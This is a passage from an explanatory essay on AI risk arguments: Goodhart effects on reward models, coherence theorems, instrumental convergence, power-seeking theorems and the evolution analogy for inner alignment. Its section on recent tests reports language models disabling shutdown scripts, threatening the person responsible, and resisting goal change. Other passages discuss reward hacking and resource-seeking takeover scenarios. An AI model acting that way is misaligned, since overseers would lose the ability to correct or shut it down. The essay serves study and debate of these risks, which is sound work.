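Now suppose that only the error changes. X follows the Cauchy distribution, which is also symmetrical about 0 with half its values between −1 and 1, but has much heavier tails, so extreme values are far more common. About 3% of errors exceed 10, and the largest of 1,000 is typically in the hundreds. The applicant with that error gets the job. Because the error is unrelated to ability, the winner's true value averages less than 0.01, hardly better than a random choice. With 100 applicants it would average about 0.06, so the larger search gives a slightly worse result.

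Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, explain the difference by how rare extremes of each component are. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1 percent of outcomes more than four standard deviations above the mean are also more than five above it. Very high values and very high errors are so rare that a high total most likely comes from both being fairly high. With heavy tails, a high total is more likely to come from one enormous error than from a combination of the two, so selecting for high totals almost entirely selects for large errors.

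Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this in general form. Take all the options whose proxy score is at least some threshold t, and keep raising t. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of those options approaches the average for all options:

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V].

If the error's tail is instead very thin, roughly thinner than any exponential curve, and true value has no upper limit, the same average grows without limit.

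Developers who train a language model on human ratings usually build a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. As a safeguard, they penalize the language model for straying far from its original behaviour. Kwa and colleagues proved that this safeguard can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the language model can then get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to its original behaviour and becoming no more useful. They then examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards that looked mostly light-tailed. When they searched for text that the larger one would overrate, they found only strings that raised the reward slightly and that a language model would almost never produce. These results are reassuring about those two models, which are small by current standards, but they provide little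 evidence about other sources of reward.

The result for thin tails also assumes that error is independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Without that assumption, a search can fail to find the best applicants even when the errors are normal. Suppose the test measures excellent and terrible applicants exactly, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for anyone whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The error still averages zero at every true value. Yet the highest scorer among 1,000 applicants will almost certainly be middling, with a true value of about 0.4 on average, and a larger search can't raise that average above 1. A review posted under Thomas and Kwa's article describes a worse case, in which an AI writes a research proposal to manipulate the expert rating it. Experts can usually tell a good proposal from a bad one, but their rating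 of this one might have nothing to do with its quality.

Optimizing a proxy doesn't always end badly. An argument that training will produce the wrong aims because the score is a proxy also needs the premise that the errors are large where the scores are highest. Someone can doubt that premise without misunderstanding optimization.

### Scoring options under uncertainty

A search needs a score for every option, but often nobody knows for certain what an option will lead to. Expected utility theory supplies a score for such cases. Each possible outcome gets a number for how desirable it is, called its utility. The expected utility of an act is the sum of these numbers, each weighted by its probability:

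EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s),

where s runs over the possible states of the world, P(s) is the probability of each, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state.

Suppose a couple are choosing between a garden and a hall for their wedding. They rate a dry garden wedding at 10, a wet one at 2, and the hall at 7 in any weather. If the chance of a dry day is 70 percent, the garden has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so they should choose it. If the chance is 60 percent, the garden's expected utility is 6.8, and they should book the hall. Utilities differ from amounts of money, because a second million usually improves a life less than the first. The scale is arbitrary, since doubling all three ratings would lead to the same choice.

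Nothing so far shows that a sensible agent has to choose this way. The usual defence starts from a theorem by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any set of outcomes with a probability for each. The philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out its four axioms in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). In plainer words, they are:

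- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30 percent chance of X to a 30 percent chance of Y when the other 70 percent leads to the same thing in both cases. The same goes for any other percentage above zero and below 100.
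- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z if Z is unlikely enough, and will keep Y if X is unlikely enough.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent's choices can fit this description without the agent calculating anything.

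### The money pump

The standard argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent whose preferences break them can lose money for nothing. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the example of someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person has a slice of mushroom pizza and a dollar, and will pay a penny to swap a slice for one they prefer. They pay one penny to swap mushroom for pineapple, another to swap pineapple for onion, and a third to swap onion for mushroom. They now have their original slice and 97 cents. After 33 rounds, they have one cent left. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to score onion above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion.

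A person who knows about all three offers in advance can avoid the money pump by stopping at the pineapple. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) therefore uses a stricter definition, in which the agent knows every choice it will face and still pays for what it could have had for free.

Yudkowsky builds a similar trap for people who break the independence axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Set the utility of winning nothing at 0 and of winning $1 million at 1. The first preference requires the utility of $5 million to be below 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The second requires it to be above 0.5/0.45, which is the same number, so no utility function can satisfy both.

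Someone can turn this into a loss by giving the player a switch, set to A, and announcing a coin toss. On heads the player gets nothing. On tails the player gets $1 million if the switch is at A, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million if it is at B. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair of gambles and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the first pair and pays another penny to move it back to A, ending up two pennies poorer than if the switch had been left alone.

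### From pizza to machines

Thornley traces the application to AI back to a 2007 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's illustration of a person whose circular preferences among three Californian cities lead them to waste a lot of money on taxis. An AI with circular preferences would likewise keep giving up things it values. Developers want competent systems, so they would presumably remove such faults, and a very capable AI might remove them itself. On this reasoning, a sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, whatever its utility function is.

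Yudkowsky made the slightly weaker claim that perfect consistency takes too much computation, but a powerful AI would look consistent to people because they wouldn't be clever enough to notice its remaining mistakes. Proponents often added that utility maximizers are dangerous because they would seek power and resist any change to their goals.

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) splits the argument into three premises: agents who break any of the axioms are exploitable, advanced AI won't be exploitable, and knowing that an AI acts like a utility maximizer helps people predict what it will do. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, rejects all three. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had already argued against the third.

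### Shah's twitching robot

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, asks the reader to imagine a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the robot's next action. Now define a utility function like this:

U(h, a) = 1 if a is what the robot would in fact do after h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets a utility of 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximizes utility. The same construction works for a system that always picks an action whose name begins with the letter A, and for any other behaviour. The claim that an AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility therefore doesn't rule out any behaviour.

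Even someone who pays to trade in a circle, like the pizza eater, can satisfy the axioms. Bales describes a person who pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. That person may simply want a carrot in the middle and an apple at the end. Similarly, someone who buys a roller coaster ticket ends up where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them. Whether the ride is a waste depends on what the rider cares about, which the axioms don't specify.

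Shah concludes that the danger comes from an AI having goals, which the theorem doesn't imply. Omohundro's argument that AIs would seek power starts by assuming that an AI has goals it tries to achieve. The fear that a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic also assumes that the function concerns broad features of the world. An error in a function that rates whole histories could do little harm, for example if it gives too high a rating to a history in which the only thing wrong is that somebody stubs a toe.

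One reply is that nobody would build a twitching robot. Shah agrees, but points out that this is a fact about what people choose to build, so it can't follow from an AI's intelligence alone.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but objects that it misses a connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. The robot's utility function only restates the list of its twitches, so it predicts nothing beyond that list. The short description "it tries to win at chess", however, predicts a great deal about thousands of games. If a short description of a system's goal predicts its behaviour this well, calling the system a utility maximizer is a substantial claim.

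In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) answers that coherence concerns the preferences an agent actually has, not ones an observer can invent for it afterwards. An agent that cares about things in the world but pursues them inconsistently has a reason to become more consistent, and this pushes it towards goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that there is some pressure towards such behaviour, but that the behaviour is not logically necessary.

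Training may add to the pressure against circular preferences. If developers reward a system for results, such as a program that runs, cycling through the same options wastes time and lowers its score, so circular preferences are unlikely to survive training.

These replies make goal-directed AI more plausible, but they do so by adding assumptions about what the AI cares about or how people train it, so Shah's objection to the original argument still stands. Defenders sometimes say that they always assumed the AI had goals and used the theorem only to describe how an agent with goals would choose. Used that way, the theorem gives no reason to expect an AI to have goals.

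### Thornley's egg and album

Thornley's objection concerns completeness. An agent that doesn't prefer either of two options may be indifferent between them, or it may be unable to rank them. Adding a small bonus to one option shows which. Someone who is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will prefer whichever pile gains an eleventh. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. This is called a preferential gap. An agent that has one violates the completeness axiom, so no utility function can represent its preferences.

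A money pump can exploit such agents too. The agent has the egg and swaps it for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg. Then it swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either, and ends up with its original egg and one dollar less. But its preferences only permit these swaps, whereas the pizza eater preferred each new slice to the one they had. Thornley proposes blocking the loss with a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Having given up the egg, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album.

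The policy never forces the agent to act against its own preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A earlier and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A, so every option that remained after the agent turned down A was worse than A. An agent that could foresee this would have taken A, so it would not face this choice.

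If Thornley is right, Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity are also in doubt, because they all assume completeness. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) argues that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable. The coin-toss trap suggests how this might work. A player who chose B before the toss and stuck to the decision would pay one penny and get the gamble they wanted. Bales reports that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid any chance of some disaster, however small, but that agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return.

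Some critics try to defend the original claim with the complete class theorem, a result in statistics showing roughly that any policy not strictly worse than another maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities. But Thornley had noted that this theorem assumes completeness and transitivity. A money pump argument that rules out cyclic preferences doesn't establish either assumption.

Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* presents a more serious difficulty. Its "Never Worse Principle" is that if one option never turns out worse than another, an agent shouldn't prefer the other. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences will break transitivity if it respects this principle, which exposes the agent to money pumps again. Thornley's proof assumes transitivity, so if Doody is right, an agent with preferential gaps can keep the proof's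 protection only by giving up the Never Worse Principle, which looks hard to deny.

One can also accept the policy but deny that it changes what observers should expect. Once the agent has turned down the egg, it acts as if it ranked the album above the egg minus a dollar. Bales suspects that the exploitability argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to predict behaviour, while Thornley is asking whether an AI will really decide by maximizing. Yet even the agent's behaviour can differ from a maximizer's. If it had not been offered the full egg, the same agent might take the egg minus a dollar over the album, and no fixed ranking of the three items matches both choices. The dispute over completeness is still open, which is enough to undermine the claim that mathematics forces advanced AI to maximize expected utility.

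It is also unclear whether a capable AI would bother to fix every weakness. Bales gives the example of a company board whose members rank three plans differently: Alice prefers Z to X to Y, Bob prefers X to Y to Z, and Carol prefers Y to Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies with such boards survive in competitive markets, presumably because few outsiders can exploit the cycle. Consistency also takes computation that might be more useful elsewhere, such as in guarding against fraudsters and shrewder investors, who can take money even from an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom. Bales therefore expects pressure for competence to push AI closer to expected utility maximization, particularly in common situations and where exploitation is a real threat, but not all the way.

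### What the argument needs

The argument for AI risk can be made without expected utility theory. It requires a system that compares plans by their consequences, has preferences about results in the wider world, and looks far enough ahead for being switched off to matter. An AI that runs a warehouse doesn't need a complete set of preferences to predict that it can't move boxes tomorrow if somebody unplugs it today. Even if it can't rank delivering eggs against delivering albums, it has a reason to keep running as long as it prefers either to delivering nothing. Bales also suggests that an AI's broad goals may matter more than a formal model of its decisions, though he would keep expected utility as one model among several.

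Maximizing expected utility isn't enough to make a system dangerous either. A trading program whose utility function gives credit only for lawful trades might maximize that function flawlessly and never break the law. Chess programs plan far better than people, but they choose only among legal moves and don't try to acquire more computers. For the argument to apply, a system's aims have to extend well beyond a single game or task.

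If the original reasoning had worked, someone who knew only that an AI was very capable could have concluded that it would maximize something. With only the weaker idea, the claim that advanced AI will plan towards distant goals has to rest on evidence about how developers train these systems and what customers pay for. That evidence could turn out to be strong, but it can change, and a critic can dispute it without making a mistake in decision theory.

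The weaker idea also gives less reason to expect that an AI will never settle for a good enough result. A maximizer whose utility is 1 if the boxes arrive and 0 if they don't prefers a 99.99 percent chance of delivery to a 99.9 percent chance, so it will take over another power station if that raises the chance even slightly. A system that merely plans towards goals might stop at 99 percent, or accept a rule against taking power stations. Anyone who argues that advanced AI would be catastrophic by default has to explain why developers would fail to build systems of this second kind.

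## Instrumental convergence

An AI that sells insurance or proves theorems would have the same reason to keep running as the warehouse AI, and so would one with an aim no person would think of. Instrumental convergence is the general claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals.

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its present name in *The Superintelligent Will*, which lists five intermediate goals: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring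 resources.

Bostrom paired instrumental convergence with the orthogonality thesis, which answers the objection that a superintelligence would be too wise to do harm. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and that skill can serve almost any final goal, including calculating the digits of pi. Instrumental convergence answers the further objection that a machine calculating pi sounds harmless. More computers would produce more digits, and people might switch the machine off, so in many situations it would have reason to acquire resources without limit and to remove threats to itself.

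Neither thesis gives a reason to think that an AI will have a bad goal. Orthogonality means only that almost any combination of intelligence and goal is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by treating what is possible as likely. In the short argument at the start, only the sentence about training can support the claim that a bad goal is likely.

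### What a listener has to picture

To understand the instrumental convergence thesis, a reader needs the concepts of a final goal, a means to that goal, and an agent that plans, in the minimal sense that AlphaGo plans. The agent must also be able to predict what would happen if somebody switched it off. AlphaGo can't do this because it models only a Go board.

These ideas aren't difficult. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, made the case using a robot that can't play good chess once it is turned off. Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew understood it and explained it to friends, while adults at some of Omohundro's lectures stood up and screamed objections. The adults could probably follow the reasoning too, but some may have doubted the premise that a chess robot would ever think about anything except chess.

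Other listeners mistakenly replace the reasoning with something more familiar. The most tempting substitute is a survival instinct, which leads to different predictions. Bostrom points out that because software can copy itself, an AI may care little about any particular copy as long as something keeps pursuing its goals. It might let somebody delete it if an identical copy were about to take over the work, which a frightened animal wouldn't do. Someone who assumes an instinct will also propose designing the AI without a fear of death, but that won't help if the AI has no such fear and protects itself only to achieve its goals.

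The instrumental convergence thesis does not depend on malice. The pi machine has no grudge against humanity, and people matter to it only as obstacles or raw material, much as a hedge matters to someone building a road. The thesis does not depend on consciousness either, because it uses "goal" in the same thin sense in which the short argument uses "aim".

Bostrom thinks Omohundro's word "drive" encourages these mistakes, because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most adults have no drive to file a tax return, but they file one whatever their goals, because not filing causes trouble that would interfere with nearly all of them.

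### Three end states against one

Bostrom claims that the intermediate goals help with "a wide range" of final goals, but doesn't say how wide. In a small example, an agent stands in front of two doors. The left door leads only to end state A. The right door leads to a room from which the agent can go on to end state B, C or D. The agent stays permanently in whichever end state it reaches.

Nobody knows the agent's goal, so suppose the values it places on the four end states are drawn at random, independently and from the same distribution, with no ties. Each end state then has a 25 percent chance of being the one the agent values most. The agent goes left only if it values A most, so the right door is best for 75 percent of goals.

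Suppose an agent can either be switched off or stay on and reach one of three other end states. If goals are evenly spread over which of the four end states they rank highest, three quarters of them favour staying on, although none gives survival any special place. With n end states available to a running agent, the share is n/(n + 1), which is 99 percent when n is 99.

This result depends heavily on the assumptions. If B, C and D always had the same value, the agent would in effect be choosing between two outcomes, and the share would fall to 50 percent. If developers chose the goal so that the agent valued A most, it would go left every time.

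### What Turner and colleagues proved

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published 2021) gives a general version of this result for Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and its actions determine the chances of reaching each next state.

Turner and colleagues took any set of rewards and considered every way of shuffling it among the states, so they didn't need to assume that the rewards were independent random draws. Suppose the rewards for the four end states are 10, 7, 4 and 1. There are 24 ways to assign them. The 10 lands on A in six of these and on B, C or D in the other 18, so the right door is best in 18 of 24 cases, again 75 percent.

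The proof exchanges the rewards of A and B in every arrangement where the left door is best, which makes the right door best instead. Different starting arrangements give different results, so at least as many arrangements favour the right door as the left. The same reasoning works whenever one set of options contains a copy of another, but a single swap guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements favour the larger set, not 75 percent. In the door example, also swapping A with C and with D gives three arrangements that favour the right door for every one that favours the left. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives quantitative results for the general case. It also drops the assumption that the agent always finds the best policy, and requires, roughly, only that changing the goal can redirect the agent's choices from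 one outcome to another.

"Power" in the title has a technical meaning. A state's power is roughly how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

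The shutdown result applies to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. If such an agent could settle in several other states, then for most arrangements of the rewards it does best to avoid an "off" state that it can't leave. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living Pac-Man can still reach thousands of lasting patterns of movement. Staying alive is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most of them are unlike the game's actual score.

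Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove it, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers anyone else. They also assumed that the agent can see the complete state of its world, but expected their main conclusions to hold without that assumption.

### Nobody draws goals from a hat

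Counting arrangements of rewards provides little evidence about a particular AI unless all the arrangements are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to specify good rewards, which makes some arrangements more likely than others.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that an agent isn't likely to do something just because most ways of rearranging its values would favour it. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If those values were swapped, the person would prefer to rob her. If blackmail and murder are also options, most ways of rearranging the values favour a crime. But the extra options don't make the person more likely to commit one, because their values weren't assigned at random. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI that developers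 have trained reasonably well.

The count also depends on how the modeler defines the states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If ten Dreamland states replaced A in the example, the left door would be best for 10 goals out of 13, or 77 percent. Either developers could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep in ten different ways is much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

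The second answer is surely right, but it is a bigger problem for the theorem than for the original argument. The warehouse AI avoids Dreamland because no boxes get moved there, however many rooms it has. That reasoning depends only on the AI having a goal about boxes, so it doesn't require counting goals. Realistic goals may even give an AI more reason to acquire resources than random goals would, since companies want AI systems that make money and finish long projects, and more computers help with both. Whether the thesis applies to a trained system then depends on what goals training has given it.

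Turner's own views show that knowing the theory doesn't settle this dispute. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Training a policy with a reward function doesn't guarantee that it will optimize that function. Two years later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner saw no good evidence that future language models would threaten humanity without somebody prompting them towards a large-scale task. Turner worried instead about people building agents and giving them such tasks, and about misuse by states.

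### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow supposes that goals are random and asks what follows. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, that might care about any detail of how the world goes, including what Sia does along the way. Given any two plans, Sia's random desires are equally likely to favour either.

That is consistent with the 75 percent figure. The agent at the doors has four plans: go left, or go right and then to B, C or D. Each plan is equally likely to be the best, and three of them start with the right door. Gallow finds the same effect in a game where Sia can take each day's prize or wait for the next one, and the game ends once Sia takes a prize. Sia will probably wait on the first day, since only one plan takes the first prize.

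Gallow agrees that random desires favour choices that lead to more choices. They also favour choices that leave less to chance and, in many decisions, choices that preserve Sia's desires. (Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the last of these in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.) Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or technology.

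A choice that leaves more options open can make survival less likely, as in Russian roulette. Sia, an agent with random desires, can take a safe option, which ends the game with Sia alive, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If Sia survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Many plans start with playing and only one starts with the safe option, so Sia is much more likely to play. A bias can also be slight. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the favoured choice out of three has a probability of 38 percent, compared with 33 percent if all three were equally likely. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence leads to catastrophe by default.

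The roulette result is strange because Sia, whose desires are random, may value having played exactly four rounds as much as another agent values a full warehouse. Most random desires resemble the utility function of Shah's twitching robot more than anything a company would train for. An AI that wants to deliver boxes next year has an obvious reason not to play. Defenders of instrumental convergence can therefore reply that Gallow has chosen the wrong goals, but they then have to say which goals AI systems will have and how they know. Gallow would welcome that, and calls for empirical work on the question.

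### From useful to catastrophic

Power can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Money would help most people with most of their goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people and the law, and so wouldn't rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. Gallow could use a billion dollars but won't spend a lifetime trying to earn it. Bostrom moves directly from the claim that certain things would help many agents to the claim that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad argues that the AI risk argument requires a much stronger claim than this, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

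Bostrom answers that what restrains people may not restrain a superintelligence. It might face no serious rivals, and better technology would make resources ever easier to acquire. Even a modest goal might not limit how many resources it uses. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then keep using resources to check and recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for those resources. This example assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility; one that accepts a good enough result would stop checking. Gallow adds that how much an agent gives up to acquire resources depends on what it cares about, so nobody can assume that more intelligent agents give up less.

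If an AI gave even moderate weight to people's lives and freedom, that might rule out a takeover. Thorstad therefore thinks that a small error in its goals, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, wouldn't be dangerous, and that defenders of the argument must show why training would produce a severe error. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. The exchange is decent evidence that the model understood what people want, but much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do when its own task was at stake.

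### One word for two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise a different objection to the argument. They reduce the argument to two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They read "intelligence" in the first premise as general intelligence, the human kind but more of it, and in the second as instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

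Müller and Cannon also don't think the argument would work if it used "intelligence" in only one sense. A generally intelligent being that outdid people at almost everything would also outdo them at ethics, and people do sometimes reflect on their goals and change them. Purely instrumental intelligence already exists in Go programs, which beat every human and threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to consider things outside the game and notice that it can't win while it is switched off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could notice this couldn't also notice that some things matter more than winning at Go.

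The mathematician Olle Häggström replies in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that being able to consider a thought is different from accepting it. For example, a more intelligent being can consider the idea that the moon is made of green cheese, but is less likely to believe it. Similarly, a Go program could consider whether killing everyone would be bad even if the killing didn't affect its results. If "bad" means bad for its goal, the answer is no, and an intelligent program would reach that answer.

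Reflection wouldn't necessarily change the goal either. Suppose an AI whose goal is to maximize paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they lead to, and switching almost always leads to fewer. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI changes its goal, and promise a huge number of them if it does.

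The reply is weaker if there are objective moral truths that move anyone who understands them. Häggström leaves that possibility open. Bostrom argues that even then an AI might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp such truths fully. Müller and Cannon's position offers only limited reassurance, since they see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though extinction might not involve harming anyone. They have a good case against the claim that a superintelligence could never rethink its goals, but the risk argument requires only that it might not rethink them, or that it might reach conclusions that would lead to human extinction.

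### Tests on current models

In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside researchers tested whether language models would act to preserve themselves or their goals. The tests typically used staged situations. For example, an office assistant might read company emails about plans to replace it, or an agent might discover that a script will shut it down before it finishes its task. In some runs, models disabled the script, threatened the person responsible, or behaved in ways that would keep training from changing their goals. The rates varied widely between models and with small changes in the instructions. Explicitly telling a model to allow the shutdown often made resistance much rarer, but didn't always eliminate it.

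Such results show that the behaviour is possible, but its cause is harder to establish. A model that disables a shutdown script may be reasoning as Omohundro's chess robot would. Alternatively, it may have given "finish the task" priority over a conflicting instruction, or imitated the many stories in its training data in which an AI fights to survive. Researchers can separate these explanations by varying the goal and whether shutdown would interfere with it. If the reasoning is instrumental, a model should resist replacement less when its successor would pursue the same goal. In some staged scenarios, models resisted replacement even then, which fits imitation better.

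Someone explaining AI risk can rely on the tests alone to show that AI systems sometimes resist shutdown, but needs the theory to make claims about far more capable systems with very different goals. A listener who knows only that a chatbot threatened an engineer may decide that it was afraid, or that the company will fix the fault in the next version. The company might succeed, since Omohundro expected these tendencies only where nobody counteracts them. But the thesis gives a reason to expect them to return whenever developers train a system to pursue long-term goals, because staying on will usually help the system achieve those goals. A listener who understands this can also work out cases the tests didn't cover, such as a system whose only aim is to finish one small job by noon.

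## Evolution as an optimizer whose products have other aims

Instrumental convergence is alarming only if training gives AI systems aims that conflict with what people want. The best-known argument that training could do this compares it to natural selection, which favoured people who spread their genes but still produced people who use contraception.

### How the parts correspond

Natural selection works without anyone choosing anything. Organisms differ, they pass some of their differences on to their offspring, and the variants that leave more copies become more common. This process tends to increase what biologists call inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism adds to later generations by having offspring and by helping relatives who carry the same genes.

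For most of human history, people who wanted sex had more children than people who didn't, so genes that contributed to the desire spread. Those people didn't have to know about genes, or even want children. Reliable contraception now lets people have sex while avoiding pregnancy. Many use it even though they know how reproduction works, because they never wanted to have as many descendants as possible.

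| Part of the analogy | Human evolution | Training an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Process that searches | Natural selection | A program that adjusts a network's settings |
| Measure it favours | Inclusive genetic fitness | The training score |
| Product | The human brain | The trained system |
| Product's aims | Sex, sweet food, friendship, children | Perhaps things that went with a high score in training |
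| Changed environment | A world with contraception and artificial sweeteners | Use outside training, with options the system never had before |

More intelligence doesn't make an optimizer's product want what it was optimized for. Pupils who learn in biology that natural selection favoured leaving many descendants rarely want a large family as a result, and an AI might likewise understand what its developers wanted without wanting it itself.

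*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses this comparison to make a claim about learned goals. It distinguishes the purpose for which a search selected something from any goal the thing itself pursues. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. In the paper's account, plants are similar because they follow rules of thumb that evolution selected, while human brains compare plans and pick the ones that score well by some standard of their own. The paper calls an optimizer produced by another optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and the process that produced it the base optimizer.

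A mesa-optimizer could do equally well on the training tasks with any of several goals. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it gets a reward only for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things get identical scores, so nothing in training favours the first over the second. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate just as skilfully, but to the red objects instead of the doors.

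This failure differs from the proxy problem, in which the measure itself misses what people want. Hubinger and colleagues call the task of choosing a good measure "outer alignment" and the task of getting the system to adopt it as its goal "inner alignment." The evolution analogy is about inner alignment. They called it an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they didn't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

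Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the evolution analogy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One example is the taste for sugar, which led our ancestors to energy-rich food such as ripe fruit. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only that selection favoured traits that spread genes could hardly have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a powerful AI's aims would be related to its training in a similarly complicated way, and that its makers couldn't predict them.

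### Pope's objections

People use the analogy to prove that such a mismatch can happen, to estimate how often it does, and to explain how. The AI researcher Quintin Pope's objections weaken some of these uses much more than others.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is mainly about capabilities. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities increase suddenly, as human abilities did once civilization began. Pope attributes the human increase to overcoming a limitation peculiar to evolution. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost when the animal dies, and selection changes the genes only slightly. Once humans could pass on what they had learned, the knowledge accumulated. An AI system already retains what it learns in training, so developers have no comparable loss to eliminate.

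One published reply disputes this account of evolutionary history. Another argues that Pope's standard is too strict, because people would have to discard almost every historical precedent if understanding the mechanism behind a case were enough to make it irrelevant to others. This is a fair defence of precedents in general, but a precedent does lose much of its force when the cause of its outcome is known and is missing from the new case.

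Pope also applies the distinction between genes and learning to values. Selection changes genes, which build a brain with certain innate rewards, and the brain then learns from experience what to value. AI training instead changes the system's settings directly. Pope adds that developers, unlike natural selection, can watch what a system is learning and correct it.

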